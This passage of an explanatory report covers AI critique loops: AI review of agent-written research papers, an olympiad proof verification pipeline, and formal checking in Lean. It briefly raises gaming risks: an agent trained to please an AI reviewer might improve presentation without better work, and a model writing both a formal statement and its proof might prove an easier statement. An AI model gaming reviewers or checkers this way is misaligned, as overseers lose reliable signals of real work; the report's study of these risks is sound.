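Two other AI models reviewed the final papers. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average score of 5.4 out of 10, and Muse Wonder gave them 4.1. Both rated novelty and generality low. No person had yet evaluated the papers, and Yang and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on these scores alone.

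### Criticism that led only to caveats

People did judge the results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data used to train a model for tables.

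The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model calls, plus computing time for experiments. It could request reviews from a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper, and from three external AI tools. It completed all the engineering, but the researchers gave its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agent's own reviews had found many of the same faults as the authors:

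| Paper | Original author's criticism | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits "appear hand-picked" | The traits are "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | The writing is "dense and heavily hedged" | There is "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" |
| Data for tables | Concluding from a few failed signals that none exist is "a huge leap" | Six "hand-designed statistics" can't establish that there is no advantage |

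Over fifteen rounds of revision, the self-review never recommended acceptance. The agents responded to basic objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the studies, even though both finished with over half of the money for model calls unspent.

Criticism sometimes led to new work. After the personas paper scored 3 out of 10 in its first review, the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer asked for. It later tested a rival method, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. But both agents had given up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

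The reviser seems to have been weaker than the critic here, as it was when models failed to use nearly faultless feedback on problems with known answers. But the critic contributed to the problem, because its reviews listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also relied too heavily on the most lenient external tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

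Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might be good enough to help train better research agents, because they reliably rejected these two bad papers. They add that they can't establish the reviews' accuracy, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A proper test would also measure how many good papers the reviewer accepts. An agent trained to satisfy such a reviewer might also learn to present its work better without doing better work.

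The study has other limits. It covered only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

In both studies of research agents, criticism improved how the agent tested or described an idea but never led it to choose a different one. The rules of Fujimura's system restricted such a change. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were free to start again, so their failure to do so is better evidence of a real weakness.

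### Five checks for an olympiad proof

Mathematical proofs are easier to critique than research plans because a reader can check each step. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a critique loop for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It used commercial models with no extra training, unlike DeepSeekMath-V2, whose developers trained its verifier on graded proofs.

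The loop works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. With a different prompt, it acts as a verifier, goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report.
4. In an optional step, it reviews the report and deletes complaints that aren't real problems.
5. It revises the solution using the report, and the loop returns to step 3.

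The report distinguishes critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the proof is incomplete. The prompt forbids the verifier from correcting any faults it finds, which keeps criticism separate from a new attempt. By contrast, GPT-3.5's critique of the gift-bag answer contained a complete new solution. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times, and stops without accepting one if serious faults persist.

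With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems. (The paper gives this as about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.) For comparison, Huang and Yang cite an independent evaluation in which each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the best for human grading. The chosen solutions scored 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok and 38.1% for GPT-5.

This difference is large, and selection from fresh attempts doesn't seem to explain it. But the comparison doesn't establish that the bug reports were responsible. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure several times per problem, and each run could include many rounds, so the budgets may have been very different. The review in the second step also helps for a reason that has little to do with criticism. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request and nearly always ran out while writing the first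 solution, so the review let it continue reasoning. Huang and Yang report that solutions improved noticeably at this step, before the verifier checked them.

The loop also did well in an outside test. The evaluation group MathArena ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, held after the code was public. The loop scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

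Like any repeated critique, the five-pass rule can catch errors that the verifier detects some of the time, but not those it never detects. Each extra pass may also reject a sound proof.

Huang and Yang write that their verifier seldom misses a critical error and that a few more readings would very likely catch any it missed. This is their impression from long use, and they did not measure it. Olympiad problems may also be unusually favourable to this method, because each is known to have a solution of reasonable length.

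Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics, has a similar generator, verifier and reviser. Mathematicians graded its solutions to open problems from the work of Paul Erdős and judged most of them wrong, even though Aletheia's verifier had accepted them. Some of the remaining proofs were correct but solved a version of the problem that Erdős clearly hadn't intended. A verifier that works well on competition problems may therefore be much less reliable in research.

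### What a formal checker settles

A formal proof checker can replace the model's verdict with an outside signal, as the checking programs did in the planning experiments. Lean, the best-known checker, takes a theorem and a proof written in a precise language and accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs for the 2024 Olympiad in Lean. Huang and Yang chose ordinary language because formal proofs are long and most mathematicians find them hard to read.

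Suppose a company releases hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by a model, and only some of them come with proofs in Lean. The strength of a Lean proof as evidence doesn't depend on how persuasive the manuscript is or which model wrote it, but the results without one still need an expert to check the argument.

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, barring a fault in Lean itself. A rejection is less informative, because the theorem may be false or the author may have left out a step that any mathematician could supply.

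Lean also can't check whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. It would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, just as a calculator would confirm the arithmetic in the gift-bag draft even though that arithmetic rests on a misreading of the problem.

A mismatch between a formal statement and the original problem can be hard to see. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. If someone enters a shop's income and costs as natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that income minus costs is never below zero, even for a shop that is losing money. A model that writes both the statement and the proof might therefore produce a valid proof of something easier than the original problem.

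People still have to check that the formal statement and the definitions it uses match the original question. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. The safest time to do this is before the model starts the proof, so that the model can't adjust the statement to fit what it manages to prove. A reader also has to check any explanation in ordinary language separately, because Lean checks only the formal version.
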